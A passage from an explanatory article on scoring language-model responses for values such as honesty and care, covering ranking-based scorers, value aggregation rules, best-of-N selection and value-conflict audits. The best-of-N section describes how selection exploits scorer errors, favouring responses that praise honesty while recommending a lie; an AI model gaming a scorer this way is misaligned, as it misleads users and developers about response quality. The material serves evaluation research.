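$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-1)}}=\frac23\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u=1+\ln 2\approx1.69$$

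This is the estimate before the last step. With only one reference text, the range is a single point, so the limit would set the score to 1.

Suppose the five reference texts score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 for honesty, and the judge places Response A between 4 and 8 in all three rankings. The most probable score for A is then about 6.0. If the judge instead places A between 0 and 4 in one of the rankings, the score drops to about 4.6, so a single ranking can move the result by more than a point. The evaluator can narrow the range in which the response must lie by drawing different reference texts for each ranking.

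The last step needs the limit because no finite score fits best when a response beats every reference text every time. The evaluator gives such a response the score of the highest reference text it beat. If the bands are equally wide, that text could score anywhere from 6 to 10, so an outstandingly honest response might get a 7 because the program drew no reference text that scored higher. A fixed set of reference texts, which Kim and colleagues also tested, would at least give every outstanding response the same maximum score.

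A subtler problem is that the evaluator puts rescaled scores into a formula designed for unscaled ones. If rescaling doubles a gap from $\ln 3\approx1.1$ to 2.2, the formula implies odds of nine to one instead of three to one, although the judges' choices haven't changed. This probably matters little when the judge ranks consistently, because the neighbouring reference texts largely fix the score, but it matters more when the rankings conflict.

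Kim and colleagues found that three rankings of six texts usually give a score within one point of the score from far more comparisons. This is practical for routine use, but it takes many more model calls than rating. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated 19 values in one call, while ranking would take 57 calls, three for each value.

The database has no entry for honesty. The nearest of its 32 values is Ross's duty of fidelity, so a developer who needs an honesty scale would have to build one, which takes about 300,000 comparisons for 10,000 texts. Kim and colleagues built further databases for Buddhist values and for texts in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, but they left out the human corrections in the three languages to save work.

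### Comparison with human readers

Twenty-five people tested the system in three ways. In all, they gave 2,000 ratings and made 1,500 judgements about the order of texts.

They first rated database texts from −10 to 10. The database scores differed from their ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by Qwen3 differed by 2.1, Gemma-3 by 2.5, and Phi-4 and Mistral by 4.2 each. The database score was closer to the human rating than the language model's rating was for 60 to 79 per cent of texts, depending on the model. Again, this compares single ratings with scores based on dozens of comparisons by several models.

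In the second test, people chose which of two texts expressed a value more strongly, and the system's choice matched theirs 85.3 per cent of the time. The two texts' scores differed by 6.44 points on average when the choices matched and by 2.80 when they didn't, so most of the mismatches involved texts with similar scores. In the third test, people sorted texts into six ordered positions. The system put 60.8 per cent of the texts in the same position as people did and 86.7 per cent within one position of it.

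These are good results, but the published tables don't show how often the evaluators agreed with one another. Random pairs are also easier than the ones a developer cares about. Response A and Response C (ask the parent how much they want to know) would probably score less than 2.8 points apart on honesty, the range where the system and people disagree most.

Advice seems to be harder to score than short texts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate how strongly 510 pieces of advice emphasised particular values. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the judge model's, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Some of the mismatch probably comes from differences among the human raters, since even trained annotators agree only moderately about which values a text expresses. The two studies used different scales and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable,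 but a developer shouldn't expect 85 per cent agreement on full responses.

### Breaking a response into statements

Rating and ranking both give a response one number without showing which part of the text produced it. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) proposed a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values, which shows which parts contributed to the score.

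A program cuts the text into chunks of up to 250 tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks each chunk into *perceptions*, short statements that express the author's outlook. A second model, ValueLlama, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value, and whether it supports or opposes it. Ye and colleagues made ValueLlama by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on questionnaire items and on the data behind Kaleido. If a statement is relevant and has a clear direction, its score is

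$$w=p(\text{support})-p(\text{oppose})$$

The text's score for the value is the average over these statements, and a value with no such statements gets no score.

Suppose the program breaks Response B into two statements. "It is better to wait than to tell the parent now" has a 10 per cent probability of supporting honesty and an 80 per cent probability of opposing it, so it scores −0.70. "A parent who asks deserves a gentle, truthful answer" scores $0.90-0.02=0.88$. The average is 0.09. A judge model might also rate B close to zero, but scoring the statements separately shows that B contains one strong consideration on each side. If honesty were irrelevant to the response, the response would get no score.

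However, $w$ measures ValueLlama's confidence in a statement's direction, not how strongly the statement expresses the value. "Honesty matters" and "honesty matters more than anything else" could both score 0.98. The method is therefore better at finding which values a response supports than at measuring how much it supports them.

Ye and colleagues checked each stage. Four annotators with training in psychology read 88 statements from 20 blog extracts and found that 88 to 96 per cent met each of three criteria, such as making sense on their own. On 200 questionnaire items about values absent from its training data, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90.0 per cent of the time and direction 91.5 per cent. The corresponding figures were 83.5 and 82.5 per cent for Kaleido, and 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. But 146 of the 200 items supported their value, so always answering "supports"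 would have scored 73 per cent on direction.

They then applied the whole method to 791 blogs. They reasoned that a person's values are fairly stable, so individual statements should usually point in the same direction as their author's average. This was true of 86.6 per cent of the 48,888 scores for individual statements. However, most statements about stimulation support it and most statements about conformity oppose it, whoever the author is. The published counts imply that a rule that ignored the author and always predicted the more common direction for each value would be right 84.5 per cent of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence that the method detects differences between people.

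A comparison with an older tool, which counts words associated with each value, was no more encouraging. For each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two tools' scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. Ye and colleagues show that the word counter makes obvious mistakes, such as assigning a blogger values that the blogger attributes to a classmate. The word counter may well be the worse tool, but correlations this low can't confirm that either one works.

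### Questionnaires and language models

Ye and colleagues also scored 17 language models by applying their method to the models' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote five questions, most of them dilemmas, for each value. For comparison, the researchers gave the models psychological questionnaires written for people, and a version of those questionnaires that rephrases each item as a request for advice.

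In both sets of questionnaire results, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across the 17 models, even those he places in opposition. For example, models that rated power highly tended to rate universalism highly too. This is probably because some models agree with nearly everything, so the results partly measure agreeableness. Subtracting each model's average rating did not produce the expected pattern, in which neighbouring values correlate positively and opposed ones negatively. That pattern did appear with open-ended answers and parsing.

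The evidence against questionnaires is convincing because it comes from the questionnaires' results, but the evidence for parsing is weaker. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned during training how values relate and uses those relations when it scores texts. If so, it could produce the expected oppositions even when the answers don't contain them.

A final test used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer according to a separate benchmark. Scores from parsing predicted this correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the rephrased questionnaire and 56.7 per cent for the original. But the parsing scores had a clear advantage because they came from the models' answers to prompts from that benchmark's dataset.

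### Do the scores move when they should?

A developer can test any of these methods by asking a model to express a value more or less strongly and checking whether the score rises or falls accordingly. Kim and colleagues did this with ten models, 32 values and 500 prompts. They instructed each model to answer as a person who strongly rejects the value (−2), slightly rejects it (−1), slightly values it (+1) or strongly values it (+2). For each prompt, they measured the change in score from the model's ordinary answer.

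Scores for Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions. Scores for GPT-4.1 and Mistral changed moderately, while those for Qwen3 and gpt-oss changed mainly in response to positive instructions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on values such as benevolence barely changed, even at −2.

A score that doesn't change could mean that the scorer is insensitive or that the model didn't follow the instruction. The published answers to one prompt help show which. Models had to answer as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and choose between a large donation to charity and a luxury they had been saving for. Gemini chose the luxury and dismissed the needs of others, Claude declined to play the role, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money between the two. For Claude and Phi-4 at least, the small change in score seems to reflect what they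 wrote.

Some responses, such as Qwen3's, are hard to score. Its answer was to donate the money, but its stated reason was that others should suffer for its choices. The action supports benevolence but the reasoning opposes it, and the definition of benevolence doesn't specify which should count.

Differences between values are harder to interpret. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction, and hedonism scores rose on request but were hard to lower. Security scores mostly fell, because the models' ordinary answers already scored highly and had little room to rise. The evaluator may contribute to this limit, since no response can score above the highest reference text it is compared with. A developer could test this by having people write answers of known strength and scoring them.

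The scores also changed in a plausible way over long conversations. When Gemma-3 and Qwen3 received an instruction about benevolence only at the start of a 100-question conversation, their scores drifted back towards neutral. They drifted slightly faster after a negative instruction than after a positive one.

### Naming a value without following it

A response can mention honesty without recommending anything honest. Suppose a model adds "I say this out of respect for honesty" to its advice. The advice is unchanged, so the honesty score should be too, but a judge may treat the word as evidence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's instructions to the judge include the rule "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." The judge must rate only the recommendation, the trade-offs and the reasoning. Their main prompts also tell the model writing the advice not to name the values.

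*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) used a trained classifier to test whether a prompt could make a 13-billion-parameter chat model express a chosen value in 1,000 dialogues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.57 with a general prompt to 0.83 with a prompt that named the value. The model may have expressed the values more strongly, or it may have repeated their names and scored higher for using those words. The classifier was also unreliable, scoring 0.66 on its own test data on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

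A judge may not ignore the value's name even when instructed to. The developer can check by scoring each response twice, with and without an added sentence that only names the value. If the added sentence raises the score, the developer can remove such sentences before scoring.

### Values that do not apply

Most values are irrelevant to most prompts, but a judge that has to score every value will score the irrelevant ones too. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore had a language model first decide which values each prompt involved, and used only those values to evaluate the responses. However, human readers gave the values the model judged irrelevant an average rating of 3.2, on a scale where 1 means no emphasis and 3 means a little. The values the advice was meant to emphasise averaged 4.6, only 1.4 points higher. People may see traces of a value that the model misses, or they may avoid the bottom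 of the scale.

Abbo and Belpaeme lower the penalty instead. Their score adds 1 for each response that expresses the value, subtracts 1 if the dialogue expressed it but the response doesn't, and subtracts 0.5 if neither does, since the value may not apply. But they count texts that oppose a value as lacking it, so if the dialogue didn't express honesty, a response that attacks honesty loses the same half point as one unrelated to honesty.

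Filtering by prompt can also miss responses that express a value. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary answers to prompts unrelated to a value scored near neutral, but that instructions shifted these scores about as much as they did for related prompts. Models can evidently bring a value into almost any answer, so a developer who scored only the prompts where honesty seemed relevant would miss a model that moralises about it when asked for a recipe. Checking both the prompt and the response for relevance is safer.

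### Refusals

A model's refusal to answer still gets a score. In the charity example, Claude said it didn't want to normalise harmful attitudes towards loved ones. A judge would probably rank that sentence as fairly benevolent, although Claude did not choose between the charity and the luxury.

Refusals can distort an average. Suppose a judge gives a model's answers to 80 prompts an average care score of 3 and its refusals of another 20 an average of 6. The overall average is 3.6, so the refusals make the model look more caring. Kim and colleagues found that refusals were most common when the instruction was to reject a value strongly, and that Claude 4 and gpt-oss refused more often than most of the other models. The developer should report the refusal rate separately, along with the average for the prompts that the model answered. Both figures are needed because a model that refuses every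 difficult prompt will have an average based only on the easy ones.

### Judges with values of their own

A judge model may be biased toward some values, and this can affect scores meant to measure something else. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked a GPT-4o judge to rate only the logic of advice, and told it not to reward or penalise the position taken. With the same prompting method, advice based on personal values such as achievement averaged 3.68 out of 5, and advice based on social values such as caring averaged 3.86. The researchers suspect that the scores partly reflected the values themselves. The model that wrote the advice may also have written weaker arguments for values that its training discourages.

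Human ratings give their suspicion some support. People rated advice from the most strongly personalised model 0.47 points higher than the judge did, but ordinary advice only 0.13 points higher. However, two people who rated the same response seldom agreed closely, so these ratings are a weak standard.

If a judge scores every text too high on a value such as honesty, ranking the response against reference texts removes that bias, because the order doesn't change. Ranking doesn't remove biases that affect only the response. The reference texts in the database are often fragments a few words long, while a chatbot's answer is a polished paragraph, so a judge that favours fluent or detailed writing could rank the answer too high every time. Using other chatbots' answers to similar prompts as reference texts would reduce this problem.

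The judge may also favour responses that resemble its own. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma-3 as the judge because its choices depended less on the order of the two texts than the other models' choices did. But Gemma-3 was also one of the ten models they tested and one of the five that ranked the texts for the database. The other four, Qwen3, Mistral, Phi-4 and gpt-oss, were also tested. Scores varied only modestly when the researchers tried different judges, which is reassuring, but judges with the same bias would also give similar scores.

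A developer can look for favouritism by having two models each score both models' responses. Suppose model 1 scores its own answers 5 for honesty and model 2's answers 3, while model 2 gives both sets a 4. The judges disagree about the gap between the two sets, so at least one of them is biased. Only human readers can show which, and they should read the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

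## Combining value scores to rank responses

A developer can send the user only one response, and so has to combine the separate scores for honesty, care and autonomy into a single ranking. Suppose an evaluator has scored the three responses in the invented example on each value, from −10 (strongly opposes it) to 10 (strongly supports it).

| Response | Honesty | Care | Autonomy | Average, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Lowest score |
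| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: tell the parent everything at once | 8 | −4 | 3 | 2.33 | **6.3** | −4 |
| B: wait, answer gently if asked | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.8 | **2** |
| C: ask how much they want to know | 6 | 1 | 6 | **4.33** | 5.5 | 1 |

With the same scores, equal weights put response C first, a heavy weight on honesty puts A first, and ranking by each response's lowest score puts B first.

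### Four rules for combining scores

In a weighted sum, like the one in the car example, the weights determine how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, one extra point of honesty makes up for one lost point of care. With weights of 0.8 for honesty and 0.1 for care, it makes up for eight. The sum sets no minimum score for any value, so a response can strongly oppose care and still rank first if it is honest enough. If care and autonomy share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first when honesty has more than two thirds of the total. B ranks first if care has more than half and the other two share the rest.

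Weighting values equally is also a choice, though developers often treat it as not choosing. Abbo and Belpaeme, for example, declare all their values equally important and average the scores. Researchers can instead fit the weights to choices or rankings, but then the weights reflect the preferences of whoever made those choices or rankings. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the rankings came from the language model that the researchers were about to fine-tune.

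The lowest-score rule allows no compensation at all. A's 8 for honesty can't offset its −4 for care. Ties are common, because the rule ignores everything above the lowest score, so (2, 2, 2) and (2, 9, 9) come out equal. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, break such ties by the sum. They also show that the average and the lowest score are two points on one scale, the generalised mean:

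$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity only the lowest matters. The formula works only with positive scores, so the invented scores have to be rescaled to between 0 and 1 first. C then ranks first down to $p=-4$, but B has overtaken it by $p=-5$. Someone therefore has to choose how far a high score on one value can compensate for a low score on another when setting $p$.

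Tu and colleagues used the lowest-score rule to select training data for emotional support conversations. A model wrote eight replies at each turn, and a judge model scored them from 0 to 1 for practical progress and for emotional quality. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the reply whose weaker score was highest. On 406 turns from new conversations, the average weaker score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and both separate scores also rose. However, the same judge model scored both the training replies and the test replies. The researchers also compared the trained model with the model before this training, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the lowest-score rule rather than from training on selected replies in general.

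*FACES* (2026), another study of emotional support, compared four rules for combining scores on the same 1,829 responses. Under a linear sum, 11 responses in the top quarter, or about 2 per cent, met the study's criterion for critical failure. None did in the top quarters under the other three rules, one of which used the lowest score. Letting high scores offset low ones therefore allowed some very bad responses through, but rarely.

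The lowest-score rule is sensitive to noise because a single score can decide the outcome. If each score in the table has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average still puts C first nearly nine times in ten, but the lowest-score rule puts B ahead of C only about three times in four.

A threshold rule discards every response that scores below a minimum on any value, then ranks the rest by the sum of their scores. With a minimum of 0, A drops out and C wins, even with 80 per cent of the weight on honesty. With a minimum of 2, only B survives. With a minimum of 3, no response survives, so the developer also needs a fallback, such as generating new responses. This rule comes closest to a prohibition, because high scores on other values cannot make up for a score below the minimum. Above the minimum, a high score on one value can still offset a low score on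 another. The rule requires scores with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models don't provide. With a minimum of 0, it also rejects a care score of −0.1 and accepts one of 0.1, although no current scorer is precise enough to justify that distinction.

The fourth rule picks the response closest to a target profile. For a target of 5 for honesty, 4 for care and 3 for autonomy, the straight-line distances are 8.5 for A, 1.4 for B and 4.4 for C, so B wins. Part of C's distance comes from scoring above the target on honesty and autonomy. If more of a value is always better, the developer should count only the shortfalls, which gives distances of 8, 1.4 and 3.

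Some systems compare responses in pairs instead. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) ranks actions by comparing each one with every other, value by value, and converting each difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. This limits the influence of very large differences. With equal weights and the invented scores, C still comes first, but A moves ahead of B, because A's 8-point deficit on care now counts for little more than a 4-point deficit would. On ValuePilot's narrower scale, from −1 to 1, this limiting effect would be much weaker.

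ValuePilot also changes the weights that people state. Forty participants rated the importance of six values from 0 to 1, and the program passed each rating through a steep curve before using it. Someone who rates curiosity 0.8 and security 0.2 is saying that curiosity matters four times as much, but the curve turns those ratings into weights of 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Luo and colleagues report that the system matched the participants' decisions better than several large language models did, so the curve may be a good description of how people choose. But a user who saw only the original ratings would be badly mistaken about how the system weighs their values.

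All these choices are value judgements. Two developers could publish the same three values and use the same scorer, yet give the user with the sick parent opposite advice because they combine the scores differently. A developer who claims to rank responses by stated values therefore also has to state the combination rule, its weights, minimums or target, and the scale on which they apply.

### When equal weights have unequal influence

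At equal weights, a value whose scores vary widely affects the ranking more than one whose scores hardly vary, so even published weights can be misleading. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* using a criterion's *reward gain*, which is the average score of responses that satisfy the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose honest responses average 6 and dishonest ones −6, while caring responses average 2 and uncaring ones −2. The gains are then 12 for honesty and 4 for care, so with equal weights honesty has three times as much influence as care.

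Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues found this with a judge model based on Mistral-7B, even though they had the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of response groups with every pair in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Part of the reason is that rescaling also multiplies the errors. Tripling the care scores in the example would give care the same gain as honesty, but would also triple any random error in them.

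Fan and colleagues' method limits how far apart two responses' scores can be on any one criterion, and it ranked responses better than the other methods they compared. They defined the correct order by how many yes-or-no criteria each response satisfies, so the result may not apply to values that a response can satisfy partially. Still, it suggests that developers should measure each value's influence, for instance by removing it and counting how many rankings change, before assuming that rescaling will help.

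### Value profiles of groups

A target profile can also come from people's own answers. Kim and colleagues use 5 per cent of the data in OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, to build profiles for 22 demographic groups. VALUEFLOW combines its two tools, the embedding and the intensity score, in this step.

For each question $q$, let $p_i$ be the share of the group that chose answer $r_i$, and $I_v(r_i)$ the answer's intensity for value $v$. The embedding model, HiVES, supplies $\omega_i$, the cosine similarity between the answer and the value. The question's contribution to the profile is

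$$\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\omega_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i\,I_v(r_i)\Big),$$

and the group's score for the value is the average over all its questions. Suppose 70 per cent of a group choose an answer with an intensity of 6 for benevolence and a similarity of 0.6, and 30 per cent choose one with an intensity of −2 and a similarity of 0.2. The average intensity is 3.6, the average similarity is 0.48, and the contribution is 1.73. An answer that has little to do with benevolence would have a similarity near zero and so hardly affect the profile.

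The weighting may also understate opposition. Because HiVES separates opposing texts from supporting ones, an opposing answer may have a low similarity even when it is entirely relevant. In the example, the contribution would be $0.6\times6=3.6$ if everyone chose the first answer and $0.2\times(-2)=-0.4$ if everyone chose the second, so each point of opposition counts a third as much as each point of support.

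The researchers then put the profile into a prompt and asked a model to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. They compared this with a prompt that only named the group.

| Model | Group named only | With profile of duties | With profile of Schwartz values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| Phi-4 | 53.2% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 57.5% | 59.4% | 58.2% |

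The better profile adds only 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, and the models still get about four questions in ten wrong. About three quarters of Phi-4's gain comes from groups defined by race and religion, where naming the group had given unusually low accuracy (42.9 and 44.5 per cent). Across the other six attributes, the Schwartz profile adds about 1.5 points on average, and it lowers accuracy for income.

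The comparison also favours the profiles because they draw on a sample of the group's real answers and the plain prompt doesn't. A fairer test would give the model the same answers directly, without converting them into values. These figures also don't separate the embedding's contribution from that of the intensity scores. Setting every $\omega_i$ to 1 could test this.

Putting a value profile in a prompt also gives only rough control over the response. When Kim and colleagues asked models to express five values at once, at strengths of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value with a strength of 2 largely determined the result. Values with negative strengths usually became weaker without turning negative. With pairs of opposed values, the models tended to favour one over the other. A developer has more control over the weights when scoring several finished responses and combining the scores than when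 writing the weights into the prompt.

### Value profiles of individual people

Group averages are a poor guide to any one member, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh work with individuals. They started with 959 people in a nationally representative US sample, all of whom had completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. They then chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values. This selection covers unusual people well, but it means the average results don't describe a typical user.

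Their system selects values before it writes anything. Let $u_v$ be the importance of value $v$ to the user, relative to that user's own average, and $r_v$ the relevance of the value to the question, which a language model sets at 0, 0.5 or 1. The system computes

$$s_v=u_v\,r_v$$

and keeps the two values with the highest results. Suppose a user scores 1.5 for achievement, 1.2 for caring, 1.0 for security and 0.8 for independent action, and asks about the parent's test result. If the relevances are 0, 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The system picks caring and independent action, and ignores achievement although it matters most to this user.

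The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt naming the two values, along with relevant values that the user cares less about. In some conditions they also changed the model itself, either by adding value vectors to its activations or by fine-tuning small sets of extra weights (LoRA). Two measures compare the judge model's value ratings with the user's profile. Rank correlation covers only the relevant values. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the proportions of the two profiles and is 0 when they are identical. The table also gives the average logic scores, out of 5.

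| Method | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation vectors | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

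Demographic information made almost no difference. Selecting the relevant values worked better than listing all 19, and the four methods that the researchers could also test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked in the same order. However, the same model selects the relevant values and determines which values the correlation covers, so methods that use its selection have an advantage.

Human readers noticed a much smaller change than the correlations suggest. They rated the two selected values 4.44 out of 6 in ordinary advice and 4.62 in advice from the prompt with selected values, a rise of 0.19 before rounding. This prompt was the mildest of the three value-targeted methods. Fine-tuning might have a more visible effect, but readers did not rate the values in the fine-tuned model's advice.

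The correlation also depended on the user's most important value, ranging from 0.41 to 0.61 with the best method. It was lowest for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's training makes it less likely to express those values.

Rank correlation would be a risky rule for choosing a response. Suppose a user ranks honesty first, autonomy second and care third. Response A's scores (8, 3 and −4) are in that order, so its correlation is 1, while C's is 0.87 and B's is 0. But the user may still value care highly, and A opposes it. The divergence measure was meant to detect differences in strength that ranks miss, and a minimum score for each value would detect this problem directly.

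### Choosing the best of N responses

Ranking is more powerful with more responses to choose from. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training and works with models available only as an online service.

Scores are partly error, so a response can win because it is good or because its score is too high. Drawing more responses gives the program more chances to find both kinds, whereas with a perfect scorer a larger $N$ could only help.

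The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, and the true values have four times the variance of the errors. Then, on average, error accounts for a fifth of the winner's scoring lead over a typical response, whatever the size of $N$. The score overstates the improvement, but the winner's average true value still rises as $N$ grows.

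Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose the true honesty of ordinary responses is spread evenly between 0 and 8, and the scorer measures it exactly. But one response in a hundred praises honesty at length while recommending a lie. Its true honesty is −2, but it scores 10.

| $N$ | Chance that the winner is a flawed response | Winner's average score | Winner's average true honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
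| 1 | 1% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 8% | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.8 | −1.2 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while true honesty peaks at $N=8$ and then falls sharply. A developer who looked only at the scores would choose $N=256$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work that found performance rising and then falling in the same way in real systems.

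Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied how to choose $N$ safely. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a program can check each answer. Three small language models wrote 512 answers to each problem, and two reward models scored them. The researchers' method uses these scores and a developer's log, which records one answer per problem and whether it was right, to estimate how accurate best-of-N would be for each $N$.

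The paper compares three rules for choosing $N$. The naive rule always uses $N=256$. *Value Maximization* picks the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy. *Safe Improvement* picks the $N$ with the highest lower confidence limit on the gain over $N=1$, and stays at $N=1$ if no lower limit is above zero. If $N=8$ has an estimated gain of 2 points with a lower limit of 0.5, and $N=64$ has an estimated gain of 3 points with a lower limit of −1, Value Maximization picks 64 and Safe Improvement picks 8.

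The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with $N=1$, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Language model | Naive, $N=256$ | Value Maximization | Safe Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
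| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

With Qwen and the OASST reward model, any $N$ above 1 made the answers worse. The naive rule did harm in all 100 repetitions, Value Maximization in 73 per cent and Safe Improvement in 14 per cent. With the Skywork reward model, the naive rule scored highest every time, and the two more cautious rules scored between 0.9 and 3.1 points lower. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of rule. With Gemma, switching from OASST to Skywork raised scores by over 16 points under every rule.

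Safe Improvement still does some harm because logs contain little information about large $N$. The winner of 256 answers is usually atypical, so the single logged answer to each problem seldom resembles it. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate that a log of 3,973 problems provides only as much information at $N=256$ as about 25 problems would.

Values are harder to check than arithmetic. To use the same method for honesty, a developer would need people to judge a few thousand logged responses, and those people would sometimes disagree or make mistakes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related audit that uses labelled responses to check whether the highest-scoring candidates really are better, and limits $N$ accordingly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead change the selection rule and prove that their variant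 avoids exploiting score errors when success means winning pairwise comparisons.

Setting a minimum score for each value before selection doesn't solve the problem, because the scores used to apply the minimum also contain errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies how two kinds of error combine, in which the filter lets some bad responses through and errors in the final score then determine whether one of them is selected. Suppose a fifth of all candidates resemble Response A, very honest but unkind, and the filter for care wrongly passes 5 per cent of those. Each candidate then has a 1 per cent chance of being an unkind response that passes the filter. With 64 candidates, the chance of at least one is 47 per cent, and if honesty has most of the weight, that response will probably be selected.

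## Auditing a model against its stated values

Best-of-N selection improves one answer at a time. An audit measures how a policy behaves over many prompts and compares the result with the standard that the developer wrote down. It has six steps:

1. The auditor fixes the stated values and their priorities in writing.
2. The auditor chooses the prompts.
3. The model answers each prompt, ideally several times, under the settings that users get.
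4. A judge model or a person scores the responses.
5. The auditor computes the policy score and its uncertainty.
6. The auditor checks the score against behaviour that played no part in computing it.

An audit starts with the stated values because an auditor who has already read the responses can usually find a meaning of "honesty" that most of them satisfy. The ranking of the values matters as much as the list. Response A (tell the parent everything at once) favours honesty, and Response B (wait, and answer gently if asked) favours care. If the developer has listed both values without ranking them, the auditor has no grounds for marking either response wrong. Once the developer has stated that honesty takes priority when the two conflict, the auditor can count how often the model's advice follows that priority.

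### Prompts on which two values conflict

Most prompts reveal little about a model's priorities. Suppose one model always puts honesty first, another always puts care first, and 50 of 1,000 test prompts are scenarios where the two values conflict. On the other 950, honesty and care recommend the same response, so both models give it. Over all 1,000 prompts, the first model follows honesty 100 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent, so both look honest. On the 50 conflict scenarios alone, the rates are 100 per cent and 0 per cent.

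A model's failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often users bring it value conflicts, so results on conflict scenarios alone don't measure that rate. An auditor who wants to estimate it needs a second set of prompts, sampled from real conversations.

Auditors can take value conflicts from theory. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) forms 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Four set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence, and the other eight set openness values against conservation values. These pairs are easy to justify, but none would produce the conflict between honesty and care in the invented case, because Schwartz places both under benevolence.

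*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) starts from the auditor's own list of values instead. Its program, ConflictScope, draws two values from the list and has a language model write a scenario in which they conflict, along with a message from a user in that situation. The model under test answers in its own words, and the program combines the results into a ranking of the values. In one scenario from the paper's conference slides, which closely resembles the invented case, a 74-year-old nursing home resident has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes it is treatable.

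Free text allows answers like Response C (ask the parent how much they want to know), which a multiple-choice test with only A and B would exclude. Models also shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal values such as user autonomy when they answered in free text, according to a summary by Paper Notes, a site that digests conference papers. According to the same summary, instructions in the system prompt improved agreement with a target ranking of values by 14 per cent.

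Good scenarios are hard to produce in quantity. To measure the side effects of training, Liu and colleagues ran ConflictScope on the 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They dropped pairs with very similar descriptions, which left 2,029 of the 2,145 possible pairs, and generated 20 scenarios for each. Only 11,188 scenarios, about 28 per cent, passed the quality checks. Each value appears in about 340 of these on average, which is enough for a fairly precise score, but each pair has only five or six. If a model's responses favour honesty over care in four of six scenarios, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 30 to 90 per cent. An auditor who cares about the priority between two values therefore needs to write many scenarios for that pair.

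### What disagreement between models reveals about a specification

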